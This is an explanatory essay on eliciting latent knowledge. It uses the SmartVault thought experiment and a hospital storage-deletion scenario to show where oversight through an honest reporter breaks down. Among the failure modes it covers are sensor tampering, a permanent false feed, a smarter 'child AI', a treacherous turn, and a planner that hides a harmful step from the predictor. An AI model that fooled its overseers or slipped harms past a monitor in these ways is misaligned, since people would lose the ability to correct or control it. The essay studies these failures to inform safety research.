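# Harms an AI model does not know about: what oversight through a truthful reporter cannot reveal

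## What is a perfect reporter supposed to reveal?

People who oversee an AI system mostly judge it by its output, such as an answer, a program or a plan. This works only while they can tell good output from bad. If the system knows things about a plan's consequences that they do not, they may approve a harmful plan because it looks good. One proposal is to train such systems to report what they know, so that people can reject plans whose consequences they would not accept. The problem of how to do this is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where latent knowledge means whatever a model has worked out or stored but does not show in its ordinary output.

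*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and standard example. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training methods that would keep AI systems safe even in the worst case. Researchers have since built benchmarks for honest reporting and tools for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. But even an honest model cannot report a harm that it never worked out. Judging how useful an honest report would be first requires specifying what an honest reporter would tell people.

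### The SmartVault

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that can work together in ways too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether they like the forecast footage, without having to follow the actions themselves, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A planner then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage scores well.

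This setup is weak because people judge the footage, and some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. The planner searches for footage that scores well, so nothing in its search rules out these sequences. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that because extra sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also consider it dangerous if people must keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

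Suppose a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will show a diamond. To get this right, its computation must somehow include information about the picture. The system therefore already contains the information that people lack, but they need a way to ask for it. The reporter is meant to provide this. It is a second output of the same network that shares the predictor's computation about the situation and answers questions in ordinary language. If it answers "No" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

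### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and ask the reporter questions whose answers they are sure of. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for them to follow. But two quite different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

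Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters by picturing both the predictor and the human observer as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilistic dependencies between them. The two networks may describe the world with different variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for the contents of every point in space. The reporter that ARC wants, the direct translator, looks up the relevant points in the predictor's network, works out which value of the person's variable they correspond to, and answers accordingly. The other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the forecast footage and the actions from the predictor, then answers with what a person would conclude from watching.

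On the easy cases, a person who watches the footage reaches the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and training cannot separate them. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistake. The reporters differ only on plans that would fool people. On those plans, the human simulator makes the same mistakes people would, and the planner again gains by deceiving them. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, therefore identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

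*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the toy example's distinction to language models. It cites earlier experiments in which models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and in which researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that track truth. These results suggest that a model often has relevant knowledge before its output reliably expresses it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a direct translator, but the results apply only to cases where the model has the knowledge.

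### ARC's success condition

ARC's formal goal is to take an ordinary model, trained without any concern for honesty, and produce a modified version that can also answer questions. The modified model must run in similar time and do about as well at the original task. Most importantly, when given a question Q, it must produce an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

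The wording is negative, and it compares one answer with another by the model's own lights. A model violates the condition if it "knows" that the diamond is gone and answers that it is there. A model with no inkling that the diamond is gone can give the same false answer and violate nothing. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals, it put the goal more simply: honest answers to straightforward questions where the right answer is unambiguous "and known by the model". The last four words mark the boundary. (ARC has no formal definition of "know" and works with informal criteria.)

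Christiano and colleagues run into this boundary themselves while discussing a better way to collect training data. They imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage with what really happened. Say the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check for numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, and the direct translator should get it right. But they add that the operator may sometimes hit on a trick that fools the AI as well, and then the direct translator also answers wrongly and loses marks for it. (The scheme fails for another reason too: a bad reporter could imitate a more thorough observer, one who checks for all hundred.)

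Put side by side, the possible cases look like this when people ask whether the diamond is still there:

| What the plan leads to | Truth | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond off in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a convincing fake, and the predictor represents the swap | No | No | Yes |
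| The thief leaves a convincing fake, and the predictor misses the swap | No | Yes | Yes |

Nearly all the work in ELK addresses the case in the third row, where a direct translator would save the diamond but a human simulator would not. In the fourth row, the choice of reporter makes no difference.

### Which questions the reporter has to answer

ARC also limits the questions to those that already mean something to people and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. It calls this goal narrow elicitation. For example, it excludes the question of whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry, but the question of whether the object grew on a strawberry plant is much closer to the kind ARC has in mind.

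ARC mainly wants to use these questions to learn the causal history behind a reassuring picture. If people on camera look safe and happy, the ordinary explanation is that they are, but the camera might instead be pointing at a film of them, at actors, or at automata built to resemble them. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from these alternatives. It does not have to describe the actual cause, and may even attribute the picture to chance or to something beyond human understanding, provided it does not affirm the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

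The line between an acceptable report and a false one can be fine. In one example, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. When Alice asks him for a random number, the machines nudge him into saying "7". The reporter may call this random, because people have no richer account of why someone picks 7. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine computes the answer and makes Bob say "Paris". The reporter would be plainly wrong to say that Bob gave this answer because he learned it at school, since people do have an account of how someone comes to know the capital of France, and here that account is false.

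Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety. If people stay safe and have room to grow wiser, they can leave the hard questions to their future selves. If it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But a narrow reporter would miss some harms. For example, a brilliant marketer might choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. The reporter would not flag the advertisement, even if the model could trace the whole effect, because the viewer has no concept for what it did to him. ARC hopes to deal with such cases by other means.

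So people could miss some harms that the model knows about, because they have no way to ask about them. In the fourth row of the table, by contrast, people ask a good question and receive a sincere but false answer. Richer questions would help with the advertisement but not with the missed swap.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this difference exact. They describe the world with a causal model, a diagram of variables and their influences on one another, and keep two versions of it: one for how the environment really works and one for what the AI agent believes about it. Suppose someone asks the agent for the value of a variable Y, and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what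 the agent has observed:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

The subscript A marks the probabilities as the agent's own. The real value of Y does not appear in the condition at all.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player was offside, and the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. If he always reports what they tell him, he is honest every time and, on average, wrong once in a hundred calls. Nobody in his position could do better. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but he believes that someone has bribed them, and he overrules a correct call. He too is honest, since he says what he believes. He has enough information to make the right call, but he gets it wrong because he is mistaken about the linesmen.

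Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent meets two conditions. It must be capable enough that its choices stay close to the best possible ones across changes in its environment. It must also be in a position to guess correctly, which means that its observations settle the value of Y with certainty. The theorem is reassuring for questions about a hidden object that leaves clear traces, but much less so for questions about what a plan will lead to, because the outcome may depend on events that nothing observable yet determines. The formalism also assumes that the agent's model contains every variable in the real environment, so it does not cover an agent that has no concept of some harm. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be when a variable maps to nothing in the agent's model.

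Under the paper's definition of honesty, an agent that gives the diamond a 60 per cent chance of being safe and a 40 per cent chance of being gone answers honestly when it says the diamond is safe. Most overseers would want to know about the 40 per cent. They can find out by asking for probabilities, which the paper sets aside for simplicity. But an honest probability is still the agent's own estimate, so an agent that puts the risk at one in a thousand will report that figure even if the risk is really one in two.

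### An assumption for argument's sake

Nobody knows how to guarantee such a reporter. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce an agent that says what its evaluators would believe, even if they judge every answer correctly during training. This can happen when the evaluators would err in some situation outside training and the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. If the evaluators' training feedback contains mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will say what the evaluators would believe. The result does not cover strategies that use other grounds for preferring the honest agent, such as inspection of the model's internals, so it is an argument against relying on feedback alone.

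Proposals that aim at honesty by design meet the other limit, in the fourth row. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its predictions. It should approximate the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports, and a guardrail blocks any output for which the predictor's estimate of harm is too high. They concede that this only partly mitigates the ELK problem, since the network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Their safety argument also leaves out harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and they treat it as a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If the data do not, the predictor can honestly underestimate the harm, and the guardrail then lets the output through.

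Suppose the training problem has been solved and the SmartVault has a direct translator. People can ask any question they can formulate about a proposed plan, and every answer is the model's best belief. What can still go wrong?

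## When does a model count as knowing about a harm?

A perfect reporter answers with the model's best belief, but a model can have the information needed to form a belief without having formed it. Suppose a hospital group tells an AI agent to cut storage costs. The agent finds a large archive of old scans that nobody at the main hospital has opened for two years, and plans to delete it. A small clinic in the group still uses the archive, and some of the clinic's patients will suffer if it is deleted. Before approving the plan, a manager asks the reporter, "Will this harm anyone?" The reporter's answer depends on which of five grades of knowledge the model has.

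The harm is represented if the computation that produces the plan already includes the clinic's doctors looking for scans that are gone. It is stored if the model's weights, the numbers set during training, contain the relevant fact but nothing in the task brings it up. For example, a manual in the training data may have explained that the clinic's imaging software keeps older scans in a folder with this archive's name. The harm is derivable if the model has all the relevant facts but has not combined them. For example, one file the agent has read may show that a network address reads from the archive every night, and another may list that address as the clinic's. The harm is discoverable if nothing the model has learned or read points to the clinic, but an access log it has not opened would show the connection.

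Finally, the harm is unconceived if the model's picture of the situation does not include the possibility. Suppose the clinic's staff never open the old scans, but their scanner checks at start-up that the archive exists and will not run without it. The agent's picture includes files and the people and programs that read them, but no machine that only needs a folder to exist.

| Grade | Answer to "Will this harm anyone?" | A narrower question, with its answer |
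|---|---|---|
| Represented | "Yes, patients at the clinic." | "How?" "Their doctors will have no earlier scans to compare." |
| Stored | "No." | "Which programs keep files in a folder with this name?" "The clinic's imaging software," if the question brings the fact back. |
| Derivable | "No." | "Who owns the address that reads from the archive every night?" "The clinic." |
| Discoverable | "Probably not." | "Have you checked who uses it?" "No." |
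| Unconceived | "Probably not." | "Does any machine need the archive in order to start?" "I don't know." |

Every answer in the table is honest, but the manager gets a warning from the general question only if the model represents the harm. The narrower questions do better, partly because they change what the model represents. In the SmartVault, the predictor works out what will happen, and the reporter then reads off the result. A language model, by contrast, reads the question before computing an answer, so the question can lead it to recall a stored fact or take a missing step of reasoning. Some of these questions are routine. Before approving any deletion, a careful manager could ask who reads from the archive. But hardly anyone would ask whether any machines need a folder to start unless they had already come across such a machine.

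### What ARC counts as knowledge

The boundary under ARC's informal criteria is near the top of the table. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together strongly suggest a model knew of a better answer than the one it gave. Four concern the question. It must be unambiguously about something in the real world, which they call Z, and the better answer must differ greatly from the one given. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must understand how people talk about Z well enough to answer correctly where people can judge for themselves. In the archive example, Z is whether the clinic depends on the archive.

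The remaining conditions tie knowledge to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Z must matter to the loss, meaning that the best output would have been different if Z had been different. Some feature of the model's computation must robustly correlate with Z, and this correlation must help to explain why the loss is low. That feature must also be active on the current input, where the model's output must score significantly better in the real world than it would if the false answer were true.

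Suppose the agent's predictor learned by forecasting which calls the hospital group's helpdesk would receive after each change to its computers. If it forecasts a burst of calls from the clinic because something in its computation tracks the clinic's use of the archive, it meets all seven criteria. If the harm is stored, the model fails on the current input, because the feature that once helped it predict the words of the manual is inactive, and it forecasts no calls. If the harm is derivable, the model has a feature for the address and another for its owner, but none that tracks the clinic's dependence on the archive. If the harm is discoverable, the model has received no information from which such a feature could detect that the clinic uses the archive. If the harm is unconceived, the model also lacks the feature, and if it has no concept for the danger, it fails the language requirement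 too.

Only the represented harm is therefore a clear case of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that their criteria are necessary, so someone could argue that a stored fact is knowledge too. They leave such disputes to human judgement until somebody solves ELK. The link to the loss still matters in practice. If the predictor's only task had been to forecast the storage bill, its loss would have been the same whether or not the clinic used the archive, so training would not have pushed it to track the clinic.

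### Stored facts that do not come up

Language models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name or date when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions without that text, each correctly in more than half of its attempts. Two of the four questions reversed the article's direction, so a model that could say where the band Oasis played its first gig, for example, also had to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

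The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered directly, and 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first. Obscure facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages, nearly as many as from the most visited fifth. But without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it stored, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Which folder a small clinic's software uses is probably an obscure fact.

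Two findings suggest that an overseer can learn more by asking specific questions and giving the model time to reason. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they stored but could not recall directly. Models also recognised answers they could not produce. The reversed questions were harder than the others when models had to supply the answer, but no harder when they could choose from a list. A manager who asks "Does the clinic's imaging software keep its scans here?" is therefore more likely to get a correct answer than one who asks what might go wrong.

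Even a very small hint can be enough for a model to correct a wrong answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models general-knowledge questions and then supplied the first token of the correct answer, usually a few characters. On answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, whereas a random first token made the models less accurate. Without the answer key, however, the models rarely found the right beginning, and a manager who could supply it would probably already know the answer. Searching over possible first characters gained little because the models ranked their own wrong start higher.

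Training can make the hint less necessary. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewards a model's rare correct attempts teaches it to reliably recall facts it has already stored, without adding new knowledge. The model must occasionally produce the right answer for this to work, so the method helps little with a fact that never appears in its attempts.

### Conclusions that the model has not drawn

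The usual logical theory of knowledge does not allow for a harm that is derivable but unknown. In this theory, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world consistent with the agent's information. If p is true in all these worlds and p implies q, then q is true in all of them too. The agent therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows, along with every logical truth. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified this problem in 1962 and named it logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent that had the two files would know about the clinic at once, and one that knew the rules of arithmetic would know the prime factors of every number.

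Real reasoners lack this ability because drawing conclusions takes time and memory. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a person writes a text and encrypts it, an equally intelligent observer might need exponentially long to work out the text. Formal work on ELK often sets this limit aside. Friedl and colleagues, for example, assume that all agents make optimal use of their models of the world. Under that assumption, if the two files together entail that the clinic reads from the archive, an agent that has read both must give that conclusion a probability of 1. A real model that has read both may give it only a few per cent.

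Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed several logics for agents with limited reasoning. In their awareness logic, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The later, best-known version calls the omniscient kind of knowledge implicit and defines explicit knowledge as

explicit knowledge of φ = implicit knowledge of φ + awareness of φ.

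Awareness thus determines which consequences of its information an agent can report. If the manager mentions the clinic, the model becomes aware of a statement it already knew implicitly and can now report it.

This definition makes questioning look easier than it is. An agent may be aware that the clinic might use the archive and still not have compared the two files. Under the definition, it would still have explicit knowledge, because it has the possibility in mind and the conclusion follows from its information. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, object that inferences within implicit knowledge can yield statements that nobody would call explicit knowledge. They revise the definition so that the worlds an agent can tell apart depend on what it is aware of. Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics fits the archive example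 better. It describes an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, so the agent can have the nightly connection in one cluster and the owner of the address in another.

Language models often behave this way. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that combine several facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They kept only questions for which the model knew every fact, and they switched off written reasoning. Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of the two-step questions from memory, and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts using invented names and mixed them with decoys, the same models answered every two-step question correctly.

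That is encouraging for the archive example, where the agent has both files in its prompt. But how well models use facts in the prompt depends on the task. In another experiment by Detkov and colleagues, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The three models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to follow one link in a text and then report a birth year. Even the best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, got only about half the answers right. Most of their advantage over the other models disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. An agent working through a hospital group's records will have far more text than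 that in its prompt.

Models combine facts much better when they can write out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four models learned invented facts through fine-tuning, a further round of training on new material. They recalled each fact perfectly and combined the facts with good accuracy when they could reason in writing, but performed only at chance level when they had to answer at once. Part of the problem may be how the models learn the facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the problem to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to produce, whereas the next step of reasoning needs it as an entity to start from. Models combined facts stored in the form that the next step needs more often than facts they already had.

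Sometimes a model has the linking fact in its computation but does not use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models correctly retrieve the middle term, such as the name of the film's director, but that their later layers often do not use it. In such a case, a perfect reporter could tell the manager who owns the address if she asked, even though the model never used that fact to work out what the deletion would do.

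These experiments probably make the problem look worse than it is in one respect, since most of the failures occur without written reasoning and AI agents usually reason before they act. But they also make it look milder, because a question about the director of *Jaws* indicates which facts to combine. The question "Will this harm anyone?" doesn't, and the two relevant files may be among thousands.

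### Possibilities that the model has not conceived

A man having a house built may fail to foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know, because the matter has never crossed his mind. The example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who did not foresee such a problem when he planned his own home. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use it to explain unawareness in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. They use "unaware" for someone who fails to foresee a possibility. A doctor decades before AIDS appeared was unaware of it, but if somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

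The same distinction applies to the scanner. A large language model has surely read about software that fails when a folder goes missing, so it may have the concept. It is still unaware in the economists' sense if its picture of this particular plan leaves that possibility out.

Standard models of uncertainty have trouble expressing this. They start from a set Ω of states, the ways the world might be, and treat an event E as a subset of Ω. Let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ the complement of a set. Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

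- U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
- U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

These seemingly modest requirements imply that no agent in a standard model can be unaware of anything. Suppose an agent is unaware of E. Then it is also unaware of U(E), and so it does not know that it does not know U(E). But no agent ever knows U(E), so "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state. The agent therefore does not know something that is true in every state, or in symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Standard models assume that agents know whatever is true in every state, so U(E) must be empty.

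Weaker assumptions hardly help. If we assume only that agents know whatever follows from what they know, an agent that is unaware of one thing knows nothing. If we assume only that agents know trivial truths about the things they are aware of, such as "if E, then E", an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog does. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses what the silence means and still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody could have come. He does not know that a man broke in, and in this model he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But the quiet night is the only state in which he is unaware of a human intruder, and the model also implies that he is aware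 of the quiet night. He is therefore aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

The problem arises because the same states represent both the analyst's list of ways the world might be and the agent's. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding states as the agent sees them, in which some statements are neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a generalised model in which several agents can be unaware of things. How much the theorem proves is somewhat disputed. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that the standard models can express two of them but may be unable to express the third.

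For someone questioning a model, the most important requirement is that an agent never knows which particular thing it is unaware of. The manager cannot get a useful answer to "What have you failed to think of?", because anything the reporter named would be something the model had thought of. She also cannot find out whether the model had considered the scanner, because asking makes the model aware of it. The harm is then discoverable, and the model can go and look for it. Asking for probabilities does not solve the problem either. A model that divides 100 per cent among the possibilities it has in mind leaves nothing for the others, unless it sets some aside for "something else".

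A model can still know in general terms that it is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* extends Fagin and Halpern's logic so that an agent can know there are facts it is unaware of without being able to name one. So if the manager asks whether the archive might have uses the model has not thought of, a perfect reporter can answer yes. But it could say the same of almost any archive, so the answer does little to help her decide whether to delete this one.

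## Can a predictor be accurate and still lose track of what matters?

A model can also lose track of something it used to follow well, because following it no longer improves its forecasts. Adam Shimi makes this argument in *Is ELK enough? Diamond, Matrix and Child AI*, a February 2022 LessWrong post that grew out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles. Shimi supposes that ARC has its direct translator and asks whether the translator would always answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" correctly.

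His two cases rule out the usual explanations for a wrong answer. The diamond has a definite location, the plan contains all the information needed to work it out, and the predictor forecasts the footage perfectly. Even so, the translator may answer "Yes" when the diamond is gone.

### A false feed that never ends

The first plan permanently takes over every sensor in the vault and makes them deliver whatever they would have recorded if the system had done nothing. Their data shows no sign of the tampering. Shimi calls this "going into the matrix", after the film about people who live in a simulation. Afterwards, a thief may take the diamond or nobody may come, so this is a large set of plans that all tamper with the sensors permanently but allow different events in the vault.

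A direct translator should tell these plans apart, answering "No" if the thief comes and "Yes" if nobody does. Whether it can depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts.

After the takeover, a thorough predictor would track both the real diamond and the simulated one in the feed. It needs the simulated diamond to predict the footage, but the real diamond no longer affects anything the sensors will show, so a predictor that saves computation can stop tracking it. It can reuse its existing diamond variable for the simulated diamond, which behaves exactly as the real one would have if the system had done nothing.

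Now suppose the thief takes the real diamond. The variable still has the value "in the vault", because it now follows the simulation. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. When people ask whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator reads the predictor's only diamond variable and answers "Yes".

| After the takeover | What the footage shows | Answer if the predictor follows both diamonds | Answer if the predictor saves effort |
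|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond, and the false feed never ends | The diamond | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond, and the true feed later returns | The diamond, then an empty pedestal | No | No |

The last row lies outside Shimi's set of plans, but it shows why the false feed has to be permanent. If the true feed is going to return, the predictor must know where the real diamond is to forecast what the camera will then show. It would also need to know this if even one sensor were outside the plan's reach.

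In the first two rows, both predictors forecast the footage perfectly, so an error measure based only on the footage cannot distinguish them. The predictor that follows a single diamond also needs less computation. Similar shortcuts are possible in more ordinary settings. For example, a model can forecast what one camera will show without computing where a visitor goes after leaving the building for the last time.

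Shimi argues that such a predictor looks possible, saves some effort and predicts accurately, so anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee has to deal with it. He writes that this design is no more probable than any other, and perhaps not very probable at all. No experiment supports the argument, and it gives no reason to think that any existing model works this way.

### Is the false answer honest?

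The "Yes" answer does not seem to violate ARC's standard. ARC's criteria tie knowledge to the training loss, and after the takeover the best forecast is the same whether the real diamond is in the vault or at the bottom of the sea. So it is not clear that the predictor knows "No" would be the better answer.

"Yes" is harder to defend as the model's best belief. If the variable now follows a simulated diamond, the predictor arguably has no belief about the real one, and a perfect reporter should answer "I don't know". That answer would be enough reason for people to reject the plan. Shimi's case therefore depends on a translator that reads the variable the same way before and after the takeover. A better translator would have to detect that the variable's meaning has changed.

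The reporter would have something to report, because the predictor has to know about the takeover. The shortcut is safe only if the false feed will never end, so the predictor must have worked out that it won't. People can use this knowledge without a better translator. If they ask "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?", the reporter answers "Yes", and they can reject the plan.

Shimi counts this as an improvement but finds it troubling. People had a perfect translator and began with a plain question about a physical object, which had a definite answer. They still had to ask a more general question, about where the system's information comes from, before they could judge the plan. For other plans, the question about sensors might fail too.

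### A plan that builds a smarter AI

The second case is meant to be such a plan. The system builds another AI, which Shimi calls a child AI. The child is strictly smarter than the predictor, so the predictor cannot forecast exactly what it will do. The predictor can forecast only that the sensors will show what they would have shown if the system had done nothing, whatever the child does. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. An ordinary player cannot predict Carlsen's next move but can be quite sure of losing.

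Many futures fit this forecast. The child might guard the diamond, or it might sell the diamond and put the sensors on a false feed. A predictor that saves computation doesn't need to work out which of these happens, because the footage is the same in all of them. Once the child exists, the predictor can stop modeling events in the vault and forecast the footage with its old model of a diamond that stays where it is.

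If people ask whether the diamond is in the vault, they again get a "Yes" that does not depend on where the diamond is. But now the question about the sensors may fail too. In the first case the predictor had to compute that the feed would be false, whereas here it never computes whether the child tampers with anything. Shimi admits that the translator's answer to a question about tampering is less obvious, but he finds it plausible that the translator would answer that there was none, since the predictor may have no separate variable for tampering and may reuse its model of an ordinary vault.

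People could expose this plan too, by asking whether it builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. The reporter would answer "Yes", because the predictor can't know that it can stop following events without knowing something about the child and what the child might do.

### Do the questions run out?

Each time a question fails, a more general one succeeds, and Shimi leaves the next step to the reader. He takes the two cases as evidence that subtler plans, or other kinds of predictor, could cause similar trouble. If so, people would have to know all the right questions in advance to be sure about the diamond. Two cases are weak evidence that the list of questions never ends, and Shimi agrees that they do not show the problem to be impossible. But people who want a guarantee need to know when they have asked enough questions, and nothing shows that the list ends.

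More general questions, such as whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors, also have a drawback. If the reporter answers yes, people still don't know whether the diamond will be safe, because that AI may never tamper with them. They can protect themselves by rejecting every such plan, but then they also lose the plans in which the AI would have guarded the diamond very well.

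One way to shorten the list is to ask why the footage will look as it does. ARC already wants something close to this from a reporter, since it wants to find out whether the ordinary explanation of a reassuring picture is true. In the first case, the ordinary explanation is that the camera is filming the diamond, and the predictor knows this is false. In the second, the predictor expects good footage because a very capable AI will ensure it, much as the chess player expects to lose because Carlsen is so good. A reporter that gave this reason would have warned people about the child even if they never thought to ask about other AIs.

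So the question about causes probably handles both of Shimi's examples if the predictor still represents the reasons for its prediction. But a predictor that saves computation might keep only the conclusion that the footage will look normal, and drop the reasoning behind it once that reasoning is no longer used.

People could also ask the reporter whether the predictor is still following the real diamond, but the predictor may not contain the answer. The question is about the predictor's own computation, and keeping a record of its shortcuts would not make its predictions more accurate.

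### Can an AI use what it does not know?

The main objection in the comments on Shimi's post is that an AI that does not know where the real diamond is cannot use that information against people. In particular, it cannot use it for a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to act against its overseers. The commenter accepts that an AI can meet ARC's standard and still give false or empty answers about things it does not know, as in both of Shimi's cases, but asks how either case would end in disaster.

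The commenter also asks how the child AI came to exist, and why an AI with an honest reporter did not apply safety techniques when it built the child. This is a fair question, since people who can train a reporter for the parent could try to train one for the child. Shimi does not explain in the story why they failed to, although in practice, too, an AI system with a reporter can hand work to one without.

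The objection is strong against deliberate betrayal, but it does not cover accidental harm. The agent that deletes the hospital group's old scans has no use for the fact that a clinic needs them, and it harms the clinic's patients because it doesn't know this.

Even for deliberate betrayal, the objection treats the AI as a single system that either knows something or does not. Shimi replies that he was thinking of the planner and the predictor as separate. The planner could then prepare a treacherous turn that the predictor does not know about, though the predictor could in principle find out if needed. A reporter that reads only the predictor could not reveal the plan.

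### Where the plan comes from

How much of Shimi's argument holds depends on the planner. Christiano and colleagues' setup needs only a planner that finds actions whose forecasts look good. The simplest such planner tries action sequences one by one and keeps the one that scores best.

A brute-force search like this has no hidden knowledge and cannot betray anyone, so the commenter is right about treachery. But the search can still do harm. If the reporter answers "Yes" for every plan with a permanent false feed, that answer does not steer the search away from plans in which the diamond disappears. The search may even favour a predictor's errors rather than just find them by chance. Both thought experiments therefore still apply, provided that the predictor takes the shortcut and people ask only about the diamond.

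A planner that has learned to devise plans is more dangerous if it is separate from the predictor, because it may contain information about how and why it chose its actions that the predictor lacks. The commenter who raised the objection thinks such a design is obviously doomed in the worst case. The problem resembles plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. A teacher who has only the essay might have to search a whole library to find the book that the student knows it came from.

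Another participant asks why a planner would try to fool the predictor if the reporter decides which plans are carried out. The commenter answers that this depends on where the plans come from. Suppose the planner writes twenty plans and the system carries out the one that the reporter approves. The planner could still put a harmful step into any of them, in a form that looks good to the predictor. An honest reporter can rule out only the harms that the predictor recognises.

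In theory, the overseers could make up for this with an enormous amount of computation. The commenter tentatively guesses that ARC would want the predictor and reporter together to be able to search all the computations the planner might have carried out. There are exponentially many of these, so in practice the overseers would need hints about what the planner actually did, for example from its internal activity.

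### One network for all three parts

The commenter proposes that the planner, the predictor and the reporter share most of their computation. One large network models the situation, and three small output sections, known as heads, use the result. The predictor head learns by forecasting data. The planner head learns by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it for actions that people rate highly. The reporter head learns to answer questions honestly. The commenter hopes that nearly all the relevant knowledge will be in the shared layers, where the reporter can access it. If that is not enough, the designers can also feed the planner head's outputs, weights and internal activity into the reporter.

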